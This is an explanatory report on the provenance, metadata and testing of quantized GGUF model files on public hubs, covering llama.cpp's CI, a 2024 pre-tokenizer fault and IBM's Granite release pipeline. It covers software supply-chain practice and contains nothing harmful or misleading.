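# Provenance, metadata and continuous integration testing of model files on public hubs

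## How a model file reaches the person who runs it

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. The full-size weights often need more memory than a personal computer has, so people who run these models locally mostly use a compressed copy. They download it from a hub, a public site that hosts model files, and the person who made the copy is often neither the model's developer nor the author of the program that runs it. The route a copy takes strongly affects how much anyone can show about its provenance (the record of its sources, how it was made and who made it), whether it works, and whether it is safe.

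The best-known hub is Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), head of the chip company Nvidia, announced an agreement to buy it for about $12.9 billion and said it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a malware scan of all its public model repositories, which numbered 3,273,389 on 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the same scan that 226,310 of them, about 7 per cent, were GGUF repositories, with 2.56 petabytes of weights.

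A repository is a folder of files under one account's name, usually with a descriptive page called the model card. GGUF is the single-file format of llama.cpp, an open-source runtime (a program that loads a model file and produces output from it). Ollama, a widely used program that builds on llama.cpp, has its own hub, the Ollama library.

### From checkpoint to laptop

Google, for example, released Gemma 3 4B, a model with about four billion weights, as a checkpoint, which consists of the trained weights at 16 bits each and separate small files for the tokenizer and other settings. The llama.cpp script `convert_hf_to_gguf.py` converts these into one GGUF file, still at 16 bits per weight. That file is 7.77 GB in ggml-org's *gemma-3-4b-it-GGUF*, a repository from the maintainers of llama.cpp.

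A second program, `llama-quantize`, makes smaller versions of the 16-bit file. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which shrinks the file and lets ordinary hardware run it. The maintainers' repository offers an 8-bit version, Q8_0, at 4.13 GB and a roughly 4-bit version, Q4_K_M, at 2.49 GB, less than a third of the 16-bit size.

The publisher then uploads the files to the hub, and the user can fetch them with one command. For the newer Gemma 4, the page for ggml-org's *gemma-4-31B-it-GGUF* gives a command made up only of the name of llama.cpp's server program, the repository name and the label Q4_K_M. The program downloads the matching file and loads it. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), loading often works by memory mapping, in which the operating system treats the file on disk as if it were already in memory and reads in parts as the program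 needs them. The runtime then computes directly with the packed low-bit weights, so the laptop never holds the 16-bit model.

Anyone with an account can take the same model through the same steps. One community upload, *gemma 3 4b it GGUF*, identifies the exact revision of the source model, names the two llama.cpp programs and lists a hash for each file. One of its files has the same name as a file in the maintainers' repository, `gemma-3-4b-it-Q8_0.gguf`, and a user cannot tell from the names alone whether the contents match. A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes, and in practice it changes whenever any byte changes. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file or its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

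### What a GGUF file contains

According to the GGUF specification, which the Linux distribution Debian carries as *gguf.md*, a file starts with a short header containing the letters GGUF, a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. A tensor is a named array of weights, such as one matrix from one layer of the model. The metadata entries follow as key-value pairs. Next, a table lists each tensor's name, dimensions, number format and the position of its data in the file. The weights come last, after padding that by default brings the length to a multiple of 32 bytes.

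Only a few metadata keys are compulsory, such as the one for the model's architecture. The specification recommends many more, and several describe the model's origin: its author, organisation, parent model, the address of its source, and the name of whoever quantized it (`general.quantized_by`). These are text fields that whoever writes the file can fill in or leave out.

Other entries, such as those for the tokenizer, change what the model produces even when the weights stay the same. The tokenizer splits text into the units, or tokens, that the model reads. If the runtime splits text differently from how it was split in training, the model receives unfamiliar input. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined files of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small programming model, that lacked the entry telling the runtime which splitting rule to apply. The runtime fell back on a generic rule, which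 changed 6 to 8 per cent of the prompt tokens, mostly in indentation and spacing. Those files scored badly at programming, but larger models missing the same entry worked, so Patodiya did not attribute the low scores to the tokenizer.

The chat template has a clearer effect. A language model continues text, so its developer trains it for conversation on dialogues in a fixed layout, with markers that open and close each speaker's turn. The template is a small program that puts the user's conversation into that layout. It also formats tool descriptions and the results of tool calls. Gemma 4's template is about 250 lines long, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* by NobodyWho, which develops a library for running models locally. Patodiya tested two community files of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that had no template. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks with the generic layout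 that the runtime used instead, and 98 and 101 with the layout that the model's developer documents.

The metadata also identifies special tokens, including the one that marks the end of an answer. The runtime stops when it reaches this token; without it, generation would continue. The file may include settings for the sampler, which at each step adjusts the model's probabilities for the next token and draws one. Developers often recommend particular values, and the order of the adjustments changes the result. GGUF now has a field for that order, but according to NobodyWho, many files omit it and rely on llama.cpp's default.

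An artefact, meaning the thing published and downloaded as one release, may be a set of files. For example, a model that accepts images needs a second, smaller model to process them, and publishers conventionally put this second model in a separate GGUF file. The community upload of Gemma 3 includes such a file.

### What quantization does to the weights

Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's older and simpler formats, cuts the weights into blocks of 32. For each block the file stores one scale *s*, and for each weight *w* a 4-bit code *q*, a whole number from −8 to 7. The quantizer divides the weight by the scale and rounds, *q* = round(*w*/*s*). The runtime multiplies back and gets *s* × *q*, which is close to *w* but seldom equal to it. Here are four weights from an imaginary block, with two possible scales:

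| Original weight | Code at *s* = 0.05 | Restored weight | Code at *s* = 0.06 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 |
| −0.31 | −6 | −0.30 | −5 | −0.30 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 0.35 | 6 | 0.36 |

The squared errors sum to 0.0006 with either scale, but they are distributed differently across the weights. A scale of 0.05 misses the weight 0.12 by 0.02, while a scale of 0.06 restores it exactly but misses the weight 0.04 by 0.02. The better scale depends on which of these two weights has more influence on the model's output. An importance matrix, or imatrix, supplies this information as statistics gathered by running the model over a sample text. The quantizer uses them to count errors in influential weights more heavily.

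In each block, thirty-two 4-bit codes take 16 bytes and a 16-bit scale adds 2. The block therefore takes 18 bytes instead of the original 64, a reduction of 72 per cent. Kurt measured nearly the same reduction for a complete model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose 14.96 GiB file became 71 per cent smaller at Q4_0.

The label on the Gemma file, Q4_K_M, belongs to a newer family of formats. In these formats, weights are stored in larger blocks of 256, and each block is divided into smaller groups. Each group has its own scale, found by searching for the one that gives the least error. Q4_K_M names a mix of formats in which some tensors get more bits than others. The file's recipe is the choice of format for every tensor.

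Quantizing a model to around 4 bits can reduce its quality only slightly. In Kurt's tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.47 over five benchmarks at 16 bits and 69.15 at Q4_K_M. The smallest 3-bit version averaged 65.49, and its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 77.63 to 68.31. These figures are for one model, which Kurt quantized from one source file with the standard llama.cpp tools. Other models and other people's conversions would have to be tested separately.

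What else goes into a conversion is the subject of Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, who write the quantization step as a function:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

*Q* is the finished file and *T* is the transformation that makes it. *W* stands for the full-precision weights, *θ* for the recipe, *C* for the imatrix and *M* for the parts other than weights, such as the tokenizer and the chat template. *E* is the build environment, which includes the quantizer's version, the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings. The tie in the table suggests how a compiler can affect a model's weights. When two scales score almost the same, a tiny difference in rounding may change which one the search selects. Two people who start from the same checkpoint and choose the same label can therefore end up with different files, even if neither made a mistake.

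### Who publishes the files

Some developers publish GGUF versions of their own models. IBM does this for its Granite family using continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests software each time it changes. IBM has separate workflows for test and production releases. The maintainers of a runtime may also convert other companies' models, as ggml-org did with Google's Gemma. A first-party release is a file from either the model's developer or the runtime's maintainers. The developer knows how the model should behave, while the maintainers know what the runtime requires of a file.

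A hub's operator can also be a publisher. Ollama fills its official library with models that other companies developed, converted to a format that llama.cpp's maintainers designed. A file that the hub's operator publishes is a registry build. Any other file is a community upload, whether it comes from a company, a well-known volunteer or a new account.

Several kinds of publisher can offer the same model. IBM's workflows cover Granite 4.2 8B and use llama.cpp release b9850. bartowski, a prolific community uploader, offers the same model with an imatrix in *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF* and lists the release as b10603, so at least the environment in the formula differs. Liu and Tsai describe the quantizer as usually a different party from the model's provider, and the 198 popular Hugging Face repositories they examined in August 2026 came from 61 publishers.

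### Five things to certify

Someone about to load one of these files may want assurance on five separate points. A file can be sound on one and still fail on another. For example, the DeepSeek-Coder files without a template contained usable weights but failed most of their tasks.

- Identity: the person or organisation named as the publisher really did publish the file.
- Integrity: the bytes on the user's disk are the ones that the publisher released.
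- Faithful derivation: the file is what the stated process produces from the stated source model, with no other change.
- Function: the file does the work that users expect of it, in the runtime that loads it.
- Benign behaviour: neither the file nor the model inside it does anything harmful that its publisher has hidden or overlooked.

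## llama.cpp and Hugging Face: model files from the runtime's own maintainers

The maintainers of llama.cpp designed the GGUF format and write the program that loads it, so few publishers know better what a file needs to work. On 20 February 2026, Georgi Gerganov, who released llama.cpp in March 2023, and the team of the company ggml.ai joined Hugging Face, which runs the best-known hub. One organisation now had the hub, the format and the runtime, and some commentators expected it to supply model files that the runtime's authors had built and tested.

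### What the maintainers promised

In Hugging Face's official announcement, *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026), Gerganov, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the company would provide long-term resources and that Gerganov's team would keep full autonomy over technical decisions.

The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement's two technical objectives in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026). One was to make it almost "single-click" to add llama.cpp support for models that already have code for transformers, Hugging Face's library of code that defines how each model calculates. Most developers release a new model with transformers code, but llama.cpp needs its own support for the same model. The teams called better compatibility "essential for wider model support and quality control". The other objective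 was to make ggml-based software easier for casual users to install and run.

A commentary on SitePoint, a site for web developers, predicted that the maintainers would publish GGUF files on the hub "tested against the same CI that builds llama.cpp", with proper metadata and provenance. The maintainers did not promise this. Their stated objectives give quality control as a reason to bring two codebases closer together, but neither objective includes testing each published file or recording how it was made. The commentary also advised readers to avoid third-party quantizations, although its sample program downloads a quantization of Llama 3.1 8B from the community uploader bartowski.

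A month later, in March 2026, the maintainers did state a preference for their own files. They accepted pull request 20827 (a proposed change to the project's code), which replaced references to other people's model files in the documentation and examples. According to the description in llama.cpp release b8468, the purpose was to refer to "known-good quantizations" under the ggml-org account rather than those of third-party uploaders. The description gives no criterion for "known-good". The maintainers may have meant that they use these files themselves, or that they trust their own conversions. If they meant that the files had passed the project's CI, the CI scripts should show it.

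### What llama.cpp's CI runs

The project's most demanding tests run from one script, `ci/run.sh`. It runs the stages below in order, and if one fails, it skips the rest and returns an error.

| Stage | What the script does | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Compiles llama.cpp in a debugging version and a release version and runs the project's test programs | A compiler warning (by default) or a failed test |
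| Embedding model | Converts BGE Small, a model that turns text into numbers for searching, to 16-bit GGUF and Q8_0, and runs both on one sentence | A program that stops with an error |
| Reranker | Converts a small Jina model that ranks search results, and has it rate three replies to "what is panda?" | A rating outside a preset range |
| Tool scripts | Runs the test scripts for the programs that split and quantize GGUF files | A failed script |
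| Language model | Converts and quantizes Qwen3 0.6B, generates text and measures perplexity | A program error, or a perplexity above 20 |
| Tests with a model | Runs further test programs on the Q4_0 file from the previous stage | A failed test |

The reranker stage is the one that checks a model's answers. The replies "hi" and "it's a bear" must each score between 0 and 0.05, and an encyclopaedia-style sentence about the giant panda must score between 0.10 and 0.30.

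The Qwen3 stage most closely resembles a publisher's work. The script downloads the weights and tokenizer of Qwen3 0.6B Base from the developer's account. It also downloads WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. It converts the model to two 16-bit GGUF files and quantizes one of them into ten smaller formats. One of these is `q4_k`, which the quantizer treats as another name for Q4_K_M, the label on the Gemma file in the previous section. The script then uses each of the twelve files to continue the phrase "I believe the meaning of life is" for 64 tokens.

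Next, the script measures how well each file predicts two passages of WikiText-2, each 1,024 tokens long. The measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here *N* is the number of tokens scored, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Any file above that limit fails the stage, except in the 2-bit format, for which the script calculates perplexity but does not apply the limit.

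A fixed perplexity limit of 20 will catch a file that produces nonsense, but it may miss a moderate loss of quality. SitePoint estimates that Q4_K_M normally adds 0.1 to 0.3 to a model's perplexity. If the 16-bit model's perplexity is well below 20, a quantized file could add many times that amount and still pass.

The stage also does not test several parts of a GGUF file that affect users. The script records the generated text but does not score it. It turns off conversation mode, so it does not use the chat template, and it has the program ignore the token that marks the end of an answer. It gathers an importance matrix only after making the ten quantized files, so none of them benefits from one. It also does not compare any output with the original model's. A separate toolkit in the repository includes a program that runs the original model, and llama.cpp (2025) repaired that program for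 Apple's M1 computers, but `run.sh` never calls it.

The unit tests do cover tokenizers, and the project tests its server program separately.

The model files can change between runs because the script downloads the current version from the main branch of each model's repository and does not check it against a fixed revision or hash. The download command skips a file that has not changed, according to a comment in Debian's *run.sh*, an earlier copy of the script. If Qwen replaced its weights, the next run would test the new ones.

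### The machines

The script can build llama.cpp for graphics chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple and the Chinese company Moore Threads, and for several kinds of processor. This is useful because each type of hardware needs its own code for the same calculations, and a fault in that code would affect only that hardware's users.

GitHub, which hosts llama.cpp's code, provides ordinary machines that compile the code for many systems and run the unit tests. On the Intel Mac, the workflow turns off Metal, Apple's graphics interface, because machines without a graphics chip had caused occasional failures.

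`run.sh` runs the heavier tests. According to llama.cpp-prismml's *CI*, a copy of the project's guide, these tests run on self-hosted machines and cover hardware that GitHub does not offer. llama.cpp's *ci : migrate ggml ci to self-hosted runners (#16116)* moved the tests to such machines in 2025, added an Nvidia T4 and an AMD V710, and made Qwen3 0.6B the test model. The guide in llama.cpp explains that outsiders can contribute a machine by asking ggml-org for an access token. On machines set to low performance, the script runs only the unit tests and skips every stage that downloads a model.

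### Which published files pass through these tests

`run.sh` downloads its models from the accounts of Qwen, Jina and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It takes only the WikiText-2 archive from ggml-org, and none of the GGUF files that ggml-org publishes. The script makes its own GGUF files, tests them and leaves them on the test machine without uploading them.

The closest match is BGE Small. ggml-org's *llama.cpp presets*, a collection of models that llama.cpp offers as ready-made settings, includes a Q8_0 file of this model, and the CI also makes one. ggml-org last updated the published file in February 2025, whereas the CI converts the model afresh with the current code. A successful run therefore shows that the current converter can produce a file that the current runtime will load, but it does not test the published file.

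The rest of ggml-org's releases are even more loosely connected to the CI tests. The account's 20 collections include Gemma 3, GPT OSS, Devstral 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, none of which appears in the script. The published files have the same maintainers as the files that the CI tests, and were presumably converted with the same software.

The maintainers do test some models in other ways. A proposal from April 2026 in llama.cpp (2026) added a GGUF file of Hunyuan-OCR, a model that reads text in images, to the documentation, together with a test. The proposal's title includes the tag "no ci", which makes the automatic system skip the change. Such tests may well be part of what the maintainers mean by "known-good", but they fall short of SitePoint's prediction that every published file would go through the project's CI.

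### The pre-tokenizer fault of 2024

A fault from 2024 shows why it matters which file a test uses. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds tokens by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining pairs that were common in a sample of text. A pre-tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks, and no token can span two chunks. One model's rule may keep 12345 in one chunk, while another's may split numbers into groups of up to three digits, giving 123 and 45. The same vocabulary can therefore produce different tokens under different rules.

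Early GGUF files did not record which rule a model needed, so llama.cpp could not choose the right one. Gerganov and other contributors fixed this in spring 2024 in *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization (#6920)*, which added a metadata entry, `tokenizer.ggml.pre`, for the name of the rule. To fill it in, the converter runs the original tokenizer on a test text, hashes the resulting tokens and looks up the hash in a list of known models. Someone has to add each new tokenizer to that list. According to the instructions in llama.cpp's *convert-hf-to-gguf-update.py*, that person also has to copy the generated code into the converter and, where necessary, add the new rule to the runtime.

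The repair could not fix files that people had already downloaded or published. Those files had no such entry, so the new runtime used a default rule that, according to Patodiya, the llama.cpp maintainers considered wrong "in almost all cases". In *llama.cpp choosing BPE pre-tokenizer logic*, ink-splatters quoted the llama.cpp code that handled this case. The program printed a warning and continued.

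JohannesGaessler quoted the full warning in *GGUF files have tokenizer issues* when reporting degraded results from a community upload. The warning, in capital letters, was that generation quality would suffer and that users should consider regenerating the model. But llama.cpp printed it among the technical messages shown during loading, and the model then loaded normally and wrote fluent text. Anyone using the model through another application could easily miss the warning, which was the only sign of trouble.

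A passing CI run would not have revealed the problem in these old files, because a test that converts a model with the repaired converter produces a working file with the new entry. Only someone who loaded the published file in the new runtime would find the problem. A publisher therefore has to retest existing files when the runtime changes, even if the files are unchanged.

Replacing the files depended on users noticing the warning and publishers responding. In *It seems the quants were created before the BPE pre-tokenizer fix?*, skruse asked a community uploader for a new version. The uploader agreed to make one that day, needed a reminder, and then replaced the file under the same name. People who had already downloaded the file still had the old version and couldn't tell from its name.

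Official conversion tools also needed fixes. ggml-org's online converter kept using the old code until a user asked for an update in *improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (hus960), and the team promptly rebuilt it. According to a proposed fix for BitNet, Microsoft's project for models with very low-bit weights, Microsoft's own conversion scripts omitted the entry and the resulting models produced incoherent text. In the discussion *Missing pre-tokenizer type*, an uploader reported having produced a faulty file with a copy of llama.cpp downloaded only the day before.

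In August 2026, more than two years after the repair, Patodiya found that 26 of 305 audited builds in Ollama's official library still lacked the entry. Twelve were the weak DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B files described earlier. The other 14 worked, so a missing entry is a reason to test a file but does not prove that it is broken.

Problems of this type recur with new models. In April 2026 Gerganov proposed a change to the converter so that Gemma 4 files would make the runtime insert a token at the beginning of the text. Around the same time, another contributor proposed two changes to how the runtime handles Gemma 4's vocabulary. Users get a runtime change when they update llama.cpp, even if they keep their old model file, but a converter change helps them only if the publisher makes a new file and they download it.

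### Maintainers' builds and community uploads

These episodes support the maintainers' preference for their own files up to a point. The maintainers learn of a change in the format before anyone else and can rebuild the affected files. They can also handle bug reports more easily when they know how the file was made. Gerganov described the difficulty in a March 2026 remark that Willison published. He said that a long chain of fragile components from different parties lies between a user's request and the model's answer, and that what the user sees is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". If the maintainers supply both the model file and the runtime, there is one fewer party to consult.

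SitePoint complains that community uploads sometimes appear days or weeks after a model's release, and that a mismatch between the quantizer's version and the runtime's can quietly reduce quality. Both complaints are plausible, but SitePoint offers no measurements, and neither problem is limited to volunteers. For Granite 4.2 8B, bartowski used a later release of llama.cpp than IBM's own workflows did.

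Community uploaders also cover far more models. Hugging Face has more than 200,000 GGUF repositories, which no small team could build and maintain. Many of these hold models modified for a particular language or task, which users would otherwise have to convert themselves.

Some uploaders also take more care over quantization than the default process requires. bartowski calibrates files with an importance matrix, which Patodiya's experiments suggest can matter a lot at low precision. For one small programming model, adding an importance matrix without changing the source weights or the recipe made three of the four failing builds usable. llama.cpp's CI would not show this benefit, because it tests only uncalibrated files and exempts the 2-bit one from its perplexity limit.

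Patodiya tested 22 popular community files, and 20 worked. The sample is small and comes from well-known repositories, so it gives little information about uploads from unknown accounts, but it is evidence against the view that third-party files are generally defective. Users can also report faults publicly on the hub's discussion pages, and volunteers corrected files after such reports.

The maintainers' policy makes sense for documentation, because an example command has to work for beginners with the current release, and the maintainers can repair a file on their own account without waiting for anyone. It is less useful to someone who needs a 3-bit version to fit a small computer, or a model that ggml-org does not offer. That person needs evidence about a particular file, such as its recipe, its calibration and its results on a functional test. Patodiya found no record of functional testing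 in the registry pages or file metadata examined for the audit.

### Nvidia's purchase and the meaning of "first party"

In early September 2026, seven months after the merger, Hugging Face accepted Nvidia's $12.9 billion offer. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, the sale had not closed, and Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

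The US Justice Department is asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials reportedly want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the hub to harm rivals. Nvidia and the department declined to comment.

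To protect its independence, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 that would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*). Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO says Hugging Face will remain an open platform* suggests that the sale could make developers who value the hub's neutrality uneasy. According to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), the thing to watch is whether Nvidia steers developers toward its own products.

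Huang has promised that Hugging Face will continue to accept models from every developer and support other companies' chips and cloud services, and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Those pledges cover access to the hub, but not how ggml-org builds or tests its files. llama.cpp's public test scripts offer one practical way to check the hardware pledge. They currently include tests on chips from several of Nvidia's competitors, and outsiders could see if the maintainers dropped those tests or let them fail for long periods.

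The purchase would also make it harder to sort publishers into categories. Since the maintainers joined Hugging Face, ggml-org's files have come from people who are both the runtime's authors and employees of the hub's operator. Nvidia also develops models, and says it has published more than 500 on Hugging Face, more than any other contributor. One of ggml-org's collections is for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 model family. Once the sale closes, a GGUF file in that collection will come from a company that owns the model, the team that converted it, the runtime that loads it and the site that distributes it.

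Such a file would be first-party in every sense. Common ownership could make identity easier to establish, since the hub's operator can confirm which accounts belong to its own staff. It could also speed up repairs when a model's developer and the runtime's maintainers have to agree on a tokenizer or a chat template. But it would not change the quantizer's rounding errors, and a user would still need a rebuild to check the file's derivation and a test of that particular file to know whether it works. Outside checks would matter more, because the company vouching for the file would also own the hub that hosts it and the software that tests it.

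## IBM Granite: a developer that converts, tests and publishes through one pipeline

llama.cpp's CI tests GGUF files that nobody publishes. IBM has a pipeline that tests the files it releases. IBM's *gguf* is a public code repository whose workflows convert the company's Granite models to GGUF, quantize them, test them and upload them to Hugging Face. A workflow is a list of steps that GitHub runs automatically. The finished files join a collection on the hub, IBM's *Granite Quantized Models*, which has held 47 items, some of them in formats other than GGUF.

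### From source model to public release

A maintainer starts a release by attaching a tag, or version label, to the pipeline's code. For Granite 3.3, a tag beginning with `test-v3.3` starts a private test release, and one beginning with `v3.3` starts a public release. The workflow then does the following:

1. It downloads the source model. IBM converts only models from its own ibm-granite account, and selects them partly by whether its partners' software can run them.
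2. llama.cpp's conversion script turns the model into a 16-bit GGUF file.
3. The quantizer makes the smaller versions. A language model can have up to 15 formats, from 2 bits to 16. Vision models have five, and the Guardian models, which screen text for risks, have four.
4. llama.cpp runs the new files in a build check.
5. The workflow uploads the files to a private or a public repository, depending on the tag.

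The private release lets IBM's staff try the files before anyone else can download them. The public release has a separate workflow, with its own list of source models and formats. According to IBM's documentation, the public files come from a second build, not the one staff tried. The two builds should match if nothing has changed in between. But IBM's settings identify a source model only by its repository name, with no revision or hash, so a change to the source weights between the two builds would reach the public files.

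### Pinned versions

For each group of models, IBM pins, or fixes in advance, the versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library and of llama.cpp. These are three of the combinations that IBM lists as having worked through the full release process:

| Source model | Architecture | Transformers | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| granite-3.3-8b-instruct | GraniteForCausalLM | 4.52.1 | b6569 |
| granite-4.1-8b | GraniteForCausalLM | 5.6.1 | b8742 |
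| granite-4.2-8b | GraniteForCausalLM | 5.8.0 | b9850 |

Pinning keeps repeated runs consistent, and it lets IBM try a new version on one group of models before moving the others.

IBM uses the same version of llama.cpp for conversion and testing. This avoids mismatches like the pre-tokenizer fault of 2024, so a failed test is more likely to come from a fault in the model or its conversion. But the test covers only that version. Someone who downloads Granite 4.2 8B today may well run it in a later release of llama.cpp, and IBM's guide to the pipeline doesn't mention retesting published files when the runtime changes.

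The number b9850 identifies the version of llama.cpp's source code but not the rest of the build environment. The workflows use compiled copies of the programs, which IBM keeps in the repository. IBM recommends compiling them on GitHub's Ubuntu machines, but maintainers can also do it by hand, with settings that avoid instructions found only on newer ARM processors. Anyone trying to reproduce a file bit for bit would want to know which compiled copy made it. For some models, even the version is uncertain, because IBM lists two versions of each program for Guardian 3.3 8B and none for Granite 3.0 and 3.1.

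One change in Transformers shows how pinning and automation work together. Some of IBM's vision models combine an image encoder with a Granite language model, and the workflow exports the language model separately before converting it. The converter uses the architecture name in the exported settings file, `config.json`, to choose its conversion code. From version 4.52.1, Transformers writes `GraniteModel` in that file instead of the correct name, `GraniteForCausalLM`. In the library's naming scheme, `GraniteModel` refers to the network without the final part that predicts the next token.

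IBM's workflow now corrects the name before every conversion of the affected models. A person converting by hand would have to find the fault and remember the fix each time. The correction is also public, so anyone who wants to rebuild one of these files can see the edit they need to make.

### Three levels of testing

| Test | When | What it covers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build check | During a release | Whether the runtime can fetch the model, start it and get one response | Logs and responses, for a limited time |
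| Acceptance suite | During a release | Features such as tool calling | The test code, on request |
| Benchmarks | After a release | Scores on MMLU, RAGBench and BFCL | Internal dashboards, on request |

As a baseline, IBM's build check requires every converted model to run successfully in llama.cpp. For maintainers testing a file by hand, IBM suggests asking why the sky is blue, allowing 128 tokens for the answer, and searching it for words such as "Rayleigh", "scatter" or "atmosphere". For vision models, it suggests testing with a photograph of cherry blossom. These checks go further than llama.cpp's CI, which does not score generated text, but a badly damaged model might still produce one relevant word in reply to such a familiar question.

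IBM added the acceptance suite for language models with Granite 4.0. It tests tool calling, in which the model generates a request for another program to carry out an action; answering from supplied documents; and "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. All three depend on the chat template, so the suite could find faults that a single plain question would miss. IBM keeps these tests proprietary and runs them from a container that requires company credentials, so outsiders can copy the pipeline and run the build check but can't run the acceptance suite.

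After a release, a separate workflow can send the quantized files to an internal system that hosts them and runs three public benchmarks. These are the only tests that measure how well each file performs. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, RAGBench tests answers based on supplied documents, and BFCL tests whether a model calls the right function with the right values. The workflow covers only language models. By default it skips any model whose GGUF file is split into parts, which leaves out very large ones, and staff can exclude particular formats.

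These scores would help someone choose between a 3-bit and a 4-bit file. But they come too late to stop a bad release, and IBM does not describe a minimum score below which it would withdraw a file.

A downloader sees almost none of this on the hub. In its two-sentence model card for *granite-4.0-h-tiny-GGUF*, IBM states that it converted the files from a Granite base model and refers readers to that model's card. The card includes no llama.cpp version or test result. bartowski's card for Granite 4.2 8B does include the llama.cpp release, so readers can learn more about how the community file was made, although IBM's pipeline includes far more testing.

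A private test suite can stop faulty releases just as well as a public one, and it has the advantage that developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. But outsiders do not know what counts as a pass, or whether the file they downloaded passed, so how much they can rely on the suite depends on how much they trust IBM.

### Faults that could get through

A model with a missing feature can easily pass a one-question check. In jacek2024's *thank you for GGUF!*, a 2025 discussion on Hugging Face, a user asked how to turn on thinking in Ollama and in LM Studio, another program for running local models. An IBM representative replied that the GGUF files did not contain the official Ollama chat template, so users would have to reproduce its logic themselves. IBM's versions in Ollama's own library did have a template that supported thinking, though not from the command line. Someone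 could therefore get different features from the same model depending on where they downloaded it, and asking it a question about the sky would not have revealed the difference.

Unsloth advertises "chat template fixes" in a later community upload, *granite-4.1-30b-GGUF*, but does not explain what it changed. IBM's template may have had a fault that IBM's tests missed, or the line may be standard text that Unsloth puts on many of its cards. Because the acceptance suite's results are not published, users have little evidence for choosing between the two templates.

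Damage from quantization is harder to notice. A low-bit model can produce fluent text yet fail every task, and a search of its output for one or two keywords may not reveal this. The benchmarks probably would, unless staff had excluded its format.

The acceptance suite and the build check both use llama.cpp, and IBM lists testing in Ollama as future work. IBM already publishes models to Ollama's registry, however, and gives users a command for running Granite 4.1 8B from it. The publishing workflow takes the finished GGUF file from Hugging Face and adds a chat template, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and sampling settings. It then creates the model on a local Ollama server, confirms that the model appears in the server's list, and uploads it. IBM describes this as a test that the model loads correctly, but none of the listed steps sends the model a prompt. The earlier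 llama.cpp tests did not use the added template and settings, which can change the model's answers.

IBM also publishes the models through Docker, whose software packages programs so that they run the same way on different machines. The Docker workflow installs the latest Docker engine and compiles Docker's model-running tool on every run, so the versions can change between runs, unlike the fixed versions IBM uses for conversion. The workflow then packages the file, uploads it and reviews the logs, again with no documented step that prompts the model.

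### What the published files record

In 2024, before the pipeline, IBM released *granite-8b-code-instruct-4k-GGUF* as a single Q4_K_M file with the upload note "upload model". In 2025, it released 15 Granite 3.2 model files of 3.1 to 16.3 GB, and the note on each upload included the workflow run number, the name of the workflow file and the tag `v3.2-rc.2`. A reader can use these details to look for the run that made the file and the version of the pipeline's code that it used.

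The workflows save the logs and the model's responses from the build check, but GitHub keeps them for at most 90 days in a public repository. GitHub also announced that, from 1 October 2026, the same policy would cover the record of the run. The runs from 2025 are well past that limit. As long as IBM keeps the tag, a reader can still use it to find the workflow's code and settings, but not evidence that the test passed.

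The message is also ordinary text. IBM's upload script accepts the workflow name and run number as optional inputs, and it can run on any computer with a valid access token for the hub. It checks that the file exists and that the token has the right format, but it does not require a test result. According to IBM, the project's maintainers can access the tokens that the release workflows use. A maintainer, or an intruder who obtained a token with write access to the official account, could therefore upload an untested file with a plausible run number. Nothing suggests that anyone has done so.

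IBM does sign other Granite files. In October 2025, Soule and Bergmann announced in *IBM Granite 4.0* that every Granite 4 checkpoint would come with a signature file, `model.sig`. IBM also signs the adapters in *granitelib-core-r1.0*, which are small sets of extra weights that fit a model to a particular task. The 2025 Granite 3.2 repository contains no signature file, but it predates the announcement. For newer GGUF files, IBM's guide to the pipeline describes no signing step.

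The checkpoint's signature cannot fill this gap. The instructions in IBM's *Signature verification*, which call the feature experimental, require the complete set of original files with nothing added or changed. Conversion to GGUF changes the bytes, so someone who has only the GGUF file cannot verify it with that signature. The pipeline could check the signature before conversion to confirm that it is starting from the weights IBM signed, but the guide does not mention such a check either.

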